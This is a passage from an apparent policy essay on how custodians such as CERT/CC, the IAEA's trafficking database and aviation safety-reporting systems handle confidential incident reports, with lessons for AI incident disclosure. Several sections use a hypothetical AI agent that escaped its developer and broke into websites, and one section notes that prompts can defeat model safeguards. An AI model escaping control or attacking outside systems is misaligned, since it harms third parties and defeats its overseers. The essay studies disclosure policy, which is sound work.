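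Iran, a Crypto AG customer, arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying.

The Swiss government received secure versions of the machines, according to the blog post on its diplomatic network. But the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported in November 2020 that a competing Swiss firm, Omnisec, had sold weak devices even to Swiss federal agencies. Both firms made fax encryption equipment, but Hinshaw and colleagues did not name the maker of the embassy's machine, so neither affair is evidence that anyone intercepted the messages of January 2020.

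Iran kept using the Swiss after these revelations. Its messages on this line were meant for the Americans anyway, so American eavesdropping would have exposed little more than what the Swiss wrote to each other about the meetings. Compromised equipment would do much more harm to a custodian that withholds part of what it knows. If the IAEA relied on such equipment, a rival could read everything the agency had promised to leave out of its reports.

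### What a messenger cannot do

Because a messenger does not edit, the sender must decide what to reveal. In the invented figures for the escaped AI agent, telling the competitor everything directly left the developer 20 worse off. Sending the same full account through a Swiss ambassador would leave the developer just as badly off, because the competitor would learn the same things. The developer could cut the sensitive parts itself, but the competitor would then have only the developer's word that the rest was accurate. A messenger also cannot usefully hide the sender, since a threat or a promise to hold fire is worthless unless the recipient knows who made it. For plain warnings between governments in a crisis, the main alternative is a direct line, such as the one the United States and China have agreed to set up for dangerous AI incidents.

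A messenger also cannot vouch for sincerity. Iran was attacked in June 2025, two days before a round of talks, and again in February 2026, soon after a round in Geneva. The attacks do not prove that the Americans negotiated in bad faith, and their envoys' reported advice to Trump suggests they were still considering a deal. But no host or go-between could have told the Iranians whether an attack was coming.

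This weakness mattered less in January 2020, because the Americans could soon test Iran's assurance that its retaliation was over. They had radar and satellites, and another missile would have shown that the assurance was false. A developer's assurance that it has shut down every copy of an escaped agent is much harder to test from outside, and a messenger could not make it more credible.

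## Telling only those who can fix the flaw: CERT/CC

Unlike a Swiss ambassador, who already knows which government should get a message, CERT/CC often has to work out which companies can repair a software flaw and tell them before attackers learn of it. In this process, which security specialists call coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately, the companies get time to repair it, and the details then become public so that users know to install the fix.

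### From private report to public note

Suppose a researcher finds that a common file-compression program lets an attacker take over any computer that opens a specially made file. The researcher reports the flaw through CERT/CC's online form, and at this stage only the researcher and CERT/CC's analysts know about it. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, a researcher who wants to stay anonymous can open an account under a pseudonym, and the companies will see only that name.

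The analysts then try to confirm the report. CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that some reports leave out details needed to reproduce the problem, and others describe flaws that the vendor, the company that makes the program, is already fixing. If the analysts accept the report, they contact the vendor. Their first email reveals very little about the flaw. In *New Case Available* (2023), an email that ended up in a mailing list's online archive, CERT/CC told the recipient only that a flaw "may affect your products" and asked them to log in.

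Next the analysts look for other affected vendors. Many companies may have built the same compression program into their own products, in which case one company writes the fix and the rest install it. The work is harder when many companies have made the same mistake separately, because each must write its own fix. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* describes how the centre dealt with thousands of vendors over an encryption error in more than 23,000 Android apps. For a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, the centre notified 1,643 vendors and was "reasonably certain" that it had missed more than a few.

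CERT/CC used to hold a separate conversation with each company, which made its analysts a bottleneck. According to CERT/CC's *Communication Topology*, the default is now a shared web platform called VINCE, where each flaw has its own private message board. The analysts invite the researcher and the affected vendors, who can then talk to each other directly. A vendor can still send the analysts a message that its competitors cannot read.

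CERT/CC limits who gets a report much more than what the report contains, so VINCE protects the discloser less than one might expect from a custodian. Everyone in a case can read the researcher's original report, and the researcher can't edit it once CERT/CC has accepted it. The developer of the escaped AI agent would therefore have to remove what it was testing and how long the escape went unnoticed before submitting the report.

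| Stage | Who knows about the flaw |
|---|---|
| Report and checking | The researcher and CERT/CC |
| First contact | The program's vendor as well |
| Wider notice | Other affected vendors, and sometimes outside experts, sponsors or operators of critical infrastructure |
| Draft note, usually one to two weeks before publication | The participants, who can now also comment on what the public will read |
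| Publication | Everyone |

During the embargo, CERT/CC asks participants to follow sharing labels. CERT/CC's *Operational Security* recommends a label for most cases that lets recipients share information on a need-to-know basis within their own organisation and with their clients. The information can therefore reach people outside the invited vendors. The researcher can still publish at any time, because CERT/CC controls only its own publications.

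The public note describes the flaw and gives any available fix or workaround. Vendors can add statements, including ones that dispute CERT/CC's assessment. When the centre announced its current policy in 2000, it said it would continue to leave out working attack code, according to Government Technology.

### Why there is a deadline

CERT/CC sets a 45-day deadline for publishing a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. Without it, a vendor could delay a repair indefinitely, since a secret flaw does it little harm. CERT/CC also worries about researchers whom vendors ignore, because in its experience many feel they have to publish the flaw themselves to force a repair, often with code that shows attackers how to use it. The deadline gives them a reason to wait. It also stops a vendor from blocking publication by refusing to reply, because CERT/CC tries to warn the other affected companies and then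 publishes anyway.

CERT/CC accepts in principle the objection that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Art Manion, its technical manager for vulnerability analysis, told a US Senate committee that warning the public without offering a defence gives adversaries an advantage (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). The centre's policy therefore lets it wait longer if the repair requires a change to an internet standard or the core of an operating system, and publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw. An AI agent breaking into websites through a flaw would probably count as an attack already under way, so the developer's competitor might not have to wait 45 days for the public note.

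With a default deadline, CERT/CC also avoids the judgement that the ICRC has to make before each public condemnation. It can publish on the due date without accusing anyone, and the same default applies to vendors of every nationality. Its exceptions are more open to suspicion, because it decides them by its own view of the community's interests.

CERT/CC's documents differ on when the 45 days start. The disclosure policy counts from the initial report, while the guide for people using the service counts from CERT/CC's first attempt to contact the vendor. The difference is small if analysts check a report in a day, but large if the report waits in a queue for three weeks.

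### When fifty companies need to know

Each company that joins a case can start its repair sooner, but it can also leak. If each of $n$ recipients independently has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is:

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

This gives about an 18% chance of a leak with 10 recipients and 64% with 50. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* makes the same point with a much more optimistic figure. Even if each recipient has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients is 63%.

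Whether telling the other 40 vendors is worth the risk depends on how many users they supply. If 10 of the 50 vendors supply 80% of users, telling those 10 protects most users at a risk of 18%. If all 50 are the same size, telling 10 leaves four-fifths of users without a fix on publication day.

A custodian can reduce the risk by telling some vendors later. Suppose each vendor's 2% risk is spread evenly over the 45 days, and 40 vendors hear only in the last week.

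| Who is told | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 10 vendors for 45 days | 18% |
| 50 vendors for 45 days | 64% |
| 10 vendors for 45 days, 40 more for the last 7 days | 28% |

All 50 vendors now have the information before publication, at less than half the risk of telling them all on the first day. CERT/CC recommends a similar order, in which companies that write the fix hear before those that only install it. This works for a shared component because the late vendors receive a finished fix. If each of the 50 has to write its own, a week may not be enough.

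CERT/CC's record suggests that 2% is too high for most recipients. Manion told the Senate that, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of "a few leaks" by organisations the centre had notified. But he could count only the leaks that someone had noticed. An engineer who passes a flaw to an intelligence service leaves no public trace, and the service also has strong reason to keep the flaw secret.

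### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 researchers reported that most modern processors could be made to reveal other programs' data, such as passwords and encryption keys. This was the first of the flaws now known as Spectre and Meltdown. The chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm had to prepare fixes with the makers of operating systems, and the companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018. They managed this embargo without CERT/CC.

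The secret came out six days early, though public information had begun to appear in November. According to Willison's *14th January 2018* (2018), the biggest clues were changes to Linux, an operating system whose developers work in the open, and one observer recognised a hurried change as a probable security fix. Google published its findings on 3 January because, according to its *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018), press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attacks.

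The 2% calculation leaves out this sort of leak. Outsiders learned where to look from the repair itself, without any recipient breaking a promise. A longer embargo gives outsiders more time to notice the repair.

Many organisations had no warning, and some repairs caused new problems. Intel's update made computers unstable, and a Windows update left some AMD machines unable to start. One of Microsoft's first repairs for older versions of Windows mistakenly let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed the technical complexity as well as the lack of time, so an embargo that held until 9 January might not have prevented all of this. He judged the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had worried too much about leaks and told too few others. He also doubted that a long embargo could have held in a case of this size, and a shorter one makes it safer to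 tell more people.

The choice of recipients also caused a political dispute. According to Defense One's *China Likely Knew about Spectre and Meltdown Bugs Before the US* (2018), chipmakers had told several Chinese companies about the flaws, including Huawei, while the US government learned of them only on publication. Witnesses told senators that the Chinese companies had probably informed their government, though they described no documented leak. Manion said vendors could have told the US government sooner, but he acknowledged their dilemma. Governments are customers and regulators, and a vendor that warns one of them has to explain why it did not warn the others.

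### A coordinator with one government behind it

CERT/CC has the same difficulty, since it may tell its American sponsors about flaws early. The US Defense Department also sponsors CERT/CC's parent institute. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes VINCE as CISA's "dedicated vulnerability coordination platform". Bean leads a team at Idaho National Laboratory that handles disclosure for CISA. This description does not establish that CISA's analysts can read every CERT/CC case, but a foreign vendor would have to trust that they cannot. The vendor would also have to accept the risk of a subpoena like the one investigators served on the parent institute.

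Chinese law creates a more definite problem for CERT/CC. Mok's *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) reports that China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued rules on security flaws on 12 July 2021, effective that September. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* says vendors must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Summaries differ on whether this duty also applies to individual researchers. According to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021), the rules also forbid giving details of a flaw to anyone overseas except the product's manufacturer. Read literally, this would stop a researcher in China from reporting an unpublished flaw in another company's product to CERT/CC.

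A Chinese vendor that finds its product affected on the first day of a 45-day embargo would have to tell the ministry 43 days before publication. If the flaw is in a shared component, the ministry also learns how to attack the products of every other company that uses it. The 2% figure does not apply here, because a vendor that obeys the law is certain to pass the information on.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023) argued in *Sleight of hand* that the rules also give China's Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, access to flaws it could not collect before. One of them told The World (2024) that it was as if American companies had to report flaws to CISA and the government then told the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database. According to Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China*, their report describes a foreign company that complied but received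 no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products. Cary and Del Rosso could not tell how many foreign companies complied.

CERT/CC's sponsors can also receive early information, and a Chinese vendor might reasonably see little difference between that and its own legal duty to report. CERT/CC, unlike the vendor, can choose what to share, but rivals can't see how it makes that choice, so its discretion gives them little reassurance.

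Microsoft faced the problem in 2025 with its own programme, which gives security companies early details of flaws in its products. At least a dozen Chinese companies were members and learned of flaws at least 24 hours before the public. That July, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies. Microsoft blamed hackers sponsored by the Chinese state and investigated whether a member of the programme had leaked the details.

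Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* reports that the first signs of the attacks appeared on 7 July, shortly after Microsoft had briefed its partners. The timing suggests a leak, but somebody else could have found the flaws independently. Microsoft never confirmed a leak and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". It also had earlier grounds for suspicion, having accused a Chinese member of breaking its secrecy agreement in 2012 and suspected at least two others of leaking in 2021.

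Microsoft then stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft could have expelled these members but kept them in the programme, and they now get a general written description when the repair comes out. The restriction applies to any country with such a law, so China could in principle end it for its companies by changing the law.

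Microsoft was limiting warnings about its own products, which it could fix itself. CERT/CC often depends on the recipient of a warning to write or install the fix. If it left out a Chinese router maker, that company's customers, including those outside China, would have no fix on the day the flaw was published. Manion acknowledged that coordinators sometimes don't notify a vendor they cannot trust to respect the embargo, and he called this a difficult choice.

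One alternative is to have several coordinators. CERT/CC already shares some cases with national teams in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every multi-vendor case. The centre is also developing Vultron, a set of common rules that would let separate organisations run a case together without VINCE. A vendor could then report to the coordinator it trusts most. But each coordinator would be another recipient, subject to its own country's laws, so the arrangement would not remove a legal duty to report.

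### When the flaw is in an AI model

CERT/CC can handle an ordinary software flaw at an AI company in the usual way, but its process is poorly suited to flaws in the model itself. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that people expect models to make mistakes. A single misclassified email is not worth reporting as a flaw in a spam filter, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is. Fixing a model may require retraining it. A company can also change a model on its own servers without users noticing, and then nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw.

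Even confirming a report takes more work. Suppose a prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions once in every 100 attempts. An analyst who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Records of such flaws are also patchy. When researchers found a way to fool an AI malware detector made by Cylance, CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw never received a number in the common CVE list.

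A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may work on its competitors' models too. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. They suggested that competition discourages sharing. Companies might exchange warnings privately, which the survey would miss, but a researcher cannot count on that and has to report to each developer separately. The forms range from 7 to 53 questions, and only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

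Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than about the developers' own channels. Most reporting forms do not ask whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, so a developer may not know how long it has to act. The team, which includes two CERT staff members, built a tool that turns one submission into a standard report and sends it to the developers, databases and coordinators the researcher picks. CERT/CC and several AI developers helped shape the tool.

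The tool would make it easier to warn competing developers, but it is not a custodian. It does not check whether the flaw is real, and the researcher decides who hears about it. The tool need not keep a copy, so there may be no central store to steal. But a researcher who selects dozens of recipients takes on the same leak risk as a case with many vendors, with no coordinator to stagger the notices. Early trials with security researchers helped the team improve the form but did not test whether developers repair flaws faster.

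AI tools that search for flaws in ordinary software can produce reports faster than people can check them, and CERT/CC already turns down some valid reports for lack of time. Suppose its analysts can check 20 reports a week and 30 arrive. After 45 days, about 64 reports are waiting, which would take about three weeks to check. If the 45-day deadline runs from the initial report, vendors lose nearly half of that time before they hear about the flaw. If it runs from first contact, they keep their 45 days, but the flaw stays unfixed three weeks longer.

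More searching also produces more duplicate reports, which analysts must recognise before they open a case. CERT/CC has found that documented cases of two people independently discovering the same flaw are relatively rare. Such cases should become more common as more people use similar tools on the same code, and some of those people will be attackers. An embargo protects users only while attackers do not know about the flaw, so 45 days of secrecy may come to provide less protection than it did in 2000.

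## Pooling incident reports: the IAEA trafficking database and aviation's reporting systems

CERT/CC treats each flaw as a separate case, and its work is largely done once users can install a fix. Other custodians keep reports for decades, because many small incidents together can show a pattern that no single contributor would notice. The IAEA does this for lost, stolen and smuggled radioactive material. In the United States, one aviation programme does it for mistakes that pilots report, and another does it for flight data from competing airlines.

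### Reporting a stolen source to Vienna

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. Any state may join, including states that do not belong to the agency. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023) describes how a report travels. Suppose thieves take a truck carrying a density gauge, a construction tool with a small radioactive source inside:

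1. The company tells its national regulator, and the police start an investigation. One of them informs the state's point of contact, an official whom the government has formally nominated to the IAEA.
2. The point of contact agrees with these authorities on what the IAEA may learn, then fills in an online notification form. Part 1 gives basic facts such as the date, the place, the material and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 describes what happened and may cover the thieves' motives or the state of the investigation, but should not name anyone.
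3. The state puts the incident in one of three groups. Group I covers incidents with a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Group III covers those where such a link is unlikely, and Group II those where nobody can yet tell.
4. If Part 2 is sensitive, the state may restrict it. The IAEA then passes on only Part 1 until the state lifts the restriction.
5. The IAEA notifies the other points of contact, who decide which of their own police, customs and regulatory officials need to know.

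| Reader | Ordinary report | Report with Part 2 restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Other participating states | Both parts | Part 1 |
| The IAEA's safeguards department and emergency centre | Both parts | Part 1 |
| Selected organisations, such as INTERPOL | Part 1 | Part 1 |
| The public | Totals only | Totals only |

The restriction hides the details of an incident but not which state reported it. Users, including those at the outside organisations, can search the database by country. Each of the 145 states may have five users, so as many as 725 officials could have access. The IAEA therefore keeps documents marked confidential out of the shared area.

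The system is also slow. The IAEA encourages states to report within 24 hours, but admits that they rarely do. Police investigating a theft may tell only the courts, so the point of contact may not hear of it for months. The IAEA runs a separate system for emergency messages and does not intend the database to provide urgent warnings.

### What the silent members leave out

In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In 2024, 32 states reported 147, according to the IAEA (2025). The IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of earlier incidents, so it does not show that more material went missing in 2025. The database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports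 that about 8% of them are classed as likely linked to trafficking or malicious use.

The other 111 states reported nothing in 2025, and participation does not oblige them to. A silent state may have lost nothing. It may also lack the detectors to notice a loss, or have decided to keep one to itself. Two invented cases show how little the number of reporting states reveals about the rest:

| | States with an incident | States that reported | Silent states with an incident |
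|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone reports | 36 | 34 | 2 of 111 |
| Most keep quiet | 87 | 34 | 53 of 111 |

In the first case, a neighbour's silence is good evidence that nothing happened there, but in the second, the chance that nothing happened is close to even. The published figures fit both cases equally well.

Outside researchers have tried to find out which case is closer to the truth. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, kept its own list of incidents from news reports and government notices. Meyer's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* counted 352 incidents for 2020 and 2021, 121 more than the IAEA had published for those years. Some of that gap may have closed as late reports arrived. In 2019, the IAEA's count was 22 higher than the center's.

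The institute's list is biased toward countries that report incidents publicly. Meyer, Lengacher and Oh, in *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, found that 83% of that year's incidents came from the only six countries that required public reporting. They took the high numbers as a sign of openness rather than poor security. Russia does not publish individual incidents and had only 50 entries on the list from 2013 to 2021, all from the media. Yet Meyer found Russian government documents that counted 209 cases of lost control over radiation sources in 2018. The Russian definition is broader, and Russia may have told the IAEA about some of these cases in confidence.

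Missing reports matter more if they concern the worst incidents. *Nuclear Trafficking* (Zaitseva, 2010) lists 19 incidents involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium, totaling about 8 kg, that governments had confirmed to the IAEA. It also identifies seven credible cases, involving 30.8 kg of highly enriched uranium, that the states concerned had not confirmed. Most of that weight comes from one case, a 1998 attempt by employees to take 18.5 kg from a Russian nuclear facility. The other six still involved about 12 kg, more than all the confirmed incidents. Russia had confirmed other large seizures on its territory, so it was not refusing to report altogether. The figures are 16 years old, and governments may have confirmed some of the cases since.

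These gaps make the database a poor measure of how much material goes missing worldwide, but individual reports can still be useful. If customs officers in one country seize an unmarked source, they can compare its photographs and serial numbers with those in another country's theft report, even if none of the other 143 states has reported anything. Canada sends incidents with a possible link to trafficking to its police, intelligence and border officials, and a smaller group reads every report for lessons.

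The database can also reveal patterns, provided the missing reports do not distort them too much. Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the database happened during authorised transport, and the share over the past decade was nearly 70%. No single state has seen enough thefts to be sure of this pattern from its own records. The institute's separate list gives the pattern some support, since 52% of its incidents of all kinds in 2019 happened while someone was moving the material.

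### The slip that NASA sends back

American aviation's reporting system relies on individuals, who have more to fear from a regulator than a state has from the IAEA. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

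The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, funded by the FAA, has taken reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others since 1976.

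The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. At least two analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, sends it back and keeps no copy. Analysts also remove the names of people and companies, and make dates and other identifying details less specific. After that, only the reporter can prove who wrote the report. This protects reporters better than a promise of secrecy would, because a court that subpoenaed NASA's files would not find their names.

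The strip also protects the pilot from penalties. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, reports it to NASA, and learns a month later that radar recorded the mistake. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
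3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot can prove, normally with the strip, that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves as evidence against anyone, except those about accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. NASA passes reports of crimes, such as drug smuggling, to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name still attached. It passes reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them.

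These exceptions keep the system from protecting serious offenders, but they also mean that it collects mainly reports of near misses. A company whose AI agent had already broken into outside websites could expect little protection from a similar scheme, since that may be a crime. Anyone proposing to copy the aviation model for AI has to decide which incidents to exclude.

NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It alerts the FAA or the airport concerned to urgent hazards after removing names, publishes a monthly newsletter and keeps a public database of selected reports. But it does not verify the reports, and it can no longer question reporters after returning their identification strips. The IAEA exposed the Niger forgeries by comparing signatures and letterheads, the kind of detail that de-identification removes.

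The protection from penalties probably also affects which mistakes pilots report to NASA. They have more reason to report mistakes that the FAA may have noticed, such as flying at the wrong altitude, than mistakes that nobody else saw. Reports of one kind of mistake may therefore rise only because the FAA has become better at detecting it.

### Flight data from competing airlines

Incident reports depend on somebody noticing a problem and choosing to write about it. Flight recorders also capture events that the crew thought too minor to mention. The FAA and the airlines started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007 to combine flight-recorder data with the airlines' internal safety reports and the FAA's own records. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the pooled data.

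Competing airlines have a good reason to pool incident reports. Suppose a badly designed approach to an airport sets off a ground-proximity warning once in every 5,000 landings, and ten airlines each land there 2,500 times a year. Each airline sees one warning about every two years and may dismiss it as a pilot's error. Their pooled reports show five a year in the same place, which suggests a fault in the approach.

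No airline wants its competitors, its passengers or the FAA to read the records of its worst landings. MITRE shows each airline its own rate of such events beside the combined rate of the others, without identifying any of them. A board of government and industry representatives approves the studies, and the FAA receives combined results rather than one airline's records. The members agree not to use the data for punishment. Since 2012 federal law has exempted such voluntary safety data from public requests for government records, though the exemption alone does not stop a court from ordering an airline to produce its own copies.

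Good data does not prevent accidents if nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. That March the NTSB reported that helicopters and commercial aircraft there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board, said the FAA could have used this information at any time to see that there was a problem.

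### What a reporter gets in return

| | IAEA database | NASA's reporting system | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any state, through an official | Individuals who work in or use the aviation system | Member airlines and other aviation organisations |
| What a reporter gains | A better chance of recovering lost material | Protection from some penalties | A comparison with the rest of the industry |
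| Who can see the raw record | Other participating states and parts of the IAEA, unless the state restricts Part 2 | NASA's analysts, and the authorities in cases of crimes or accidents | The airline that supplied it and MITRE |
| What comes back | Other states' reports, bulletins and analyses | The dated strip, safety alerts and a public database | Combined rates and studies |

The IAEA offers the weakest reward for reporting, because a participating state can read other states' reports even if it sends none. Reporting a theft helps a state's neighbours but may embarrass the state itself, and a state that keeps quiet loses little except some help in finding the material. In aviation, by contrast, a pilot who sends no report gets no strip, and an airline must contribute its own data to see how it compares with the others.

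The IAEA could deny access to states that never report, but this would shut out states that have had no incidents. It would also keep warnings from the border guards who might find the stolen material. States outside the programme already receive nothing back, even if they send reports.

The IAEA could not easily copy NASA's practice of removing identities from reports. Removing the country from a theft report would protect the state that lost the material, but police elsewhere would no longer know where to start searching or whom to call. NASA can remove a pilot's name because the hazard usually lies in a runway, a procedure or a piece of equipment that other pilots will use. The FAA can also reward the pilot by waiving a penalty. The IAEA has no penalty to waive when a state loses a hospital's radiation source, so it relies mostly on persuading governments that reporting is worth the embarrassment.

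## What published incident totals can still give away

The public sees only totals from the IAEA's trafficking database, and an airline in the ASIAS programme sees only a combined rate for its competitors. But a reader with one more piece of information can often use a total to identify a particular state, company or incident.

### Subtracting last year's edition

Anyone who keeps an old copy of a running total can subtract it from the new one to find how many incidents were added. IAEA (2024) put the trafficking database's total since 1993 at 4,243 incidents, and the next two editions gave 4,390 and 4,626. The differences are the 147 incidents of 2024 and the 236 of 2025. The subtraction does no harm here because the IAEA publishes the yearly totals anyway, but a custodian could not hide its yearly totals by publishing only running ones.

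The same step works on each category. The earlier column below comes from *IAEAのインシデント及び不正取引データベース(ITDB)に係る2025年版ファクトシートの概要*, a summary by Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA), and the later one comes from Nuclear Engineering International.

| Group | Total to end of 2024 | Total to end of 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: likely trafficking or malicious use | 353 | 359 | 6 |
| II: intent undetermined | 1,065 | 1,120 | 55 |
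| III: trafficking unlikely | 2,972 | 3,147 | 175 |
| All | 4,390 | 4,626 | 236 |

The difference between two published totals shows only the net change. If the IAEA had moved one old case out of Group I during 2025, there would have been seven new ones rather than six. Its figures for 2024 differ slightly between documents. An IAEA press release lists 21 incidents in Group II and 123 in Group III, while the Japanese summary lists 22 and 122. Either someone reclassified one incident or one of the documents contains an error.

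When a category has few incidents, subtracting one published total from the next can isolate a single incident. Group I had three cases in 2024. If the IAEA updated its totals every month, the Group I total would not have changed in at least nine months, and a rise of one would have tied one case of likely trafficking to a particular month.

Extra details about a small group of incidents make them easier to identify. According to the IAEA, the authorities seized all the material in the three Group I (likely trafficking) cases, none of which involved plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the most dangerous class of radiation source. The summary also lists 20 thefts in 2024, 11 in Group II and seven in Group III. If the IAEA counted thefts the same way throughout, the other two must be in Group I, so two of the three likely trafficking cases were thefts, although this is not stated in the summary.

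### Subtracting one's own reports

Contributors can learn more than the public because they know what they sent in. Suppose four frontier developers report nine AI incidents in a year and the custodian publishes only the total. A developer that filed five knows the other three filed a total of four. If it shares its count with a second developer that filed one, and the second does the same, both know the remaining two filed a total of three. Any three developers who share their counts can work out the fourth's exact number.

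What a total reveals about individual members hardly matters in the IAEA's database, where participating states can already read one another's reports, but it matters a great deal when competitors see only the total. If ASIAS had only two airlines, the combined rate an airline saw for the others would be its one competitor's rate.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that a company could also learn about a competitor's incident by submitting carefully crafted reports and combining them with published totals. They call this a Sybil attack, a term for one participant posing as several. The paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out how companies should report attacks on AI agents.

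Suppose a custodian publishes a category only once it contains five reports. A developer wants to know whether any competitor's agent has escaped, so it files four false reports of escapes. If the category then appears with a count of five, exactly one genuine report has come from someone else.

The custodian could require reports from five different contributors instead of just five reports, but a company might register several subsidiaries as contributors. The custodian would also have to check that contributors are separate organisations and that their reports are true. A system that did not verify reports, like NASA's for pilots, would be easier to fool.

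### Matching the figures with the news

Outsiders can also use what governments and newspapers have already published. In 2026 Tom Pashby, a British journalist, obtained a list of the incidents that the UK had reported to the IAEA since 2015. The nuclear regulator, ONR, does not report UK incidents to the database and held no such list, according to its *IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database* (2026). The Home Office, the interior ministry, held one and released eight entries.

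Pashby (2026), in *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*, matched one entry, a 2021 case of lost and found fluorine-18 (a short-lived isotope used in medical scans), to a news agency report from that year. Another entry was the murder of Alexander Litvinenko with polonium-210. He died in 2006, but the Home Office listed the case under 2016, perhaps because a public inquiry reported that year. The wrong year would have hidden an ordinary lost source, but most readers would recognise a polonium poisoning without a date.

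The IAEA had kept the British reports confidential but could not control the British government's copy, just as the ICRC could not control the Pentagon's copies of its reports on Guantánamo. An outsider who subtracts eight incidents from a total of several thousand learns almost nothing about the other states. But in the example with four developers, if regulators or courts forced three to publish their lists, anyone could work out how many incidents the fourth had reported.

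A change in the total can also be a clue. The number of incidents in the trafficking database rose notably in 2006 and 2007 because one state changed its reporting practices, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which did not name the state. Someone who knew which government had changed its practices could use the size of the rise to estimate how many reports it was sending.

### Hiding small numbers and large contributors

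Many statistical offices set a minimum cell size, which means they publish a figure only if enough contributors stand behind it. Leaving one cell blank is not enough. If the IAEA had hidden the Group I figure for 2024 but published the total and the other two groups, any reader could have recovered it:

$$147 - 22 - 122 = 3$$

It would also have had to hide a second figure and the running totals, since subtracting the previous year's total of 350 from 353 gives the same answer. Readers lose the most from the rule where incidents are rare and serious, because those are the numbers they most want.

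Merging categories loses less information, but it can mislead. Groups I and II together had 25 incidents in 2024 and 61 in 2025. Of the 36 additional cases, 33 were of undetermined intent, but a reader who saw only the combined totals might fear a surge in smuggling.

Requiring a minimum number of contributors before publishing a total does not protect the largest one. If five developers report nine incidents in all and one of them reports eight, the total is close to that developer's own figure. Statistical offices therefore also use dominance rules, which limit how much of a published figure may come from one contributor.

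American competition law once had a well-known rule of this kind. In a 1996 policy, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge surveys of prices and wages among competing health-care providers, except in extraordinary circumstances, if the surveys met these conditions:

1. A third party managed the survey.
2. The data were more than three months old.
3. At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
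4. No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, by weight.
5. Recipients could not work out any particular provider's prices or pay.

The agencies set these conditions to stop providers from using surveys to coordinate prices, but they are also useful for incident reports, because a hospital that could work out a rival's prices from an average could also have worked out its accident record from a total. Four developers could never meet the conditions, and five could meet them with nine incidents only if none had filed more than two. If a custodian withheld the total for this reason, the developers would learn that one of them had gone over the limit, and that developer would know it was the one.

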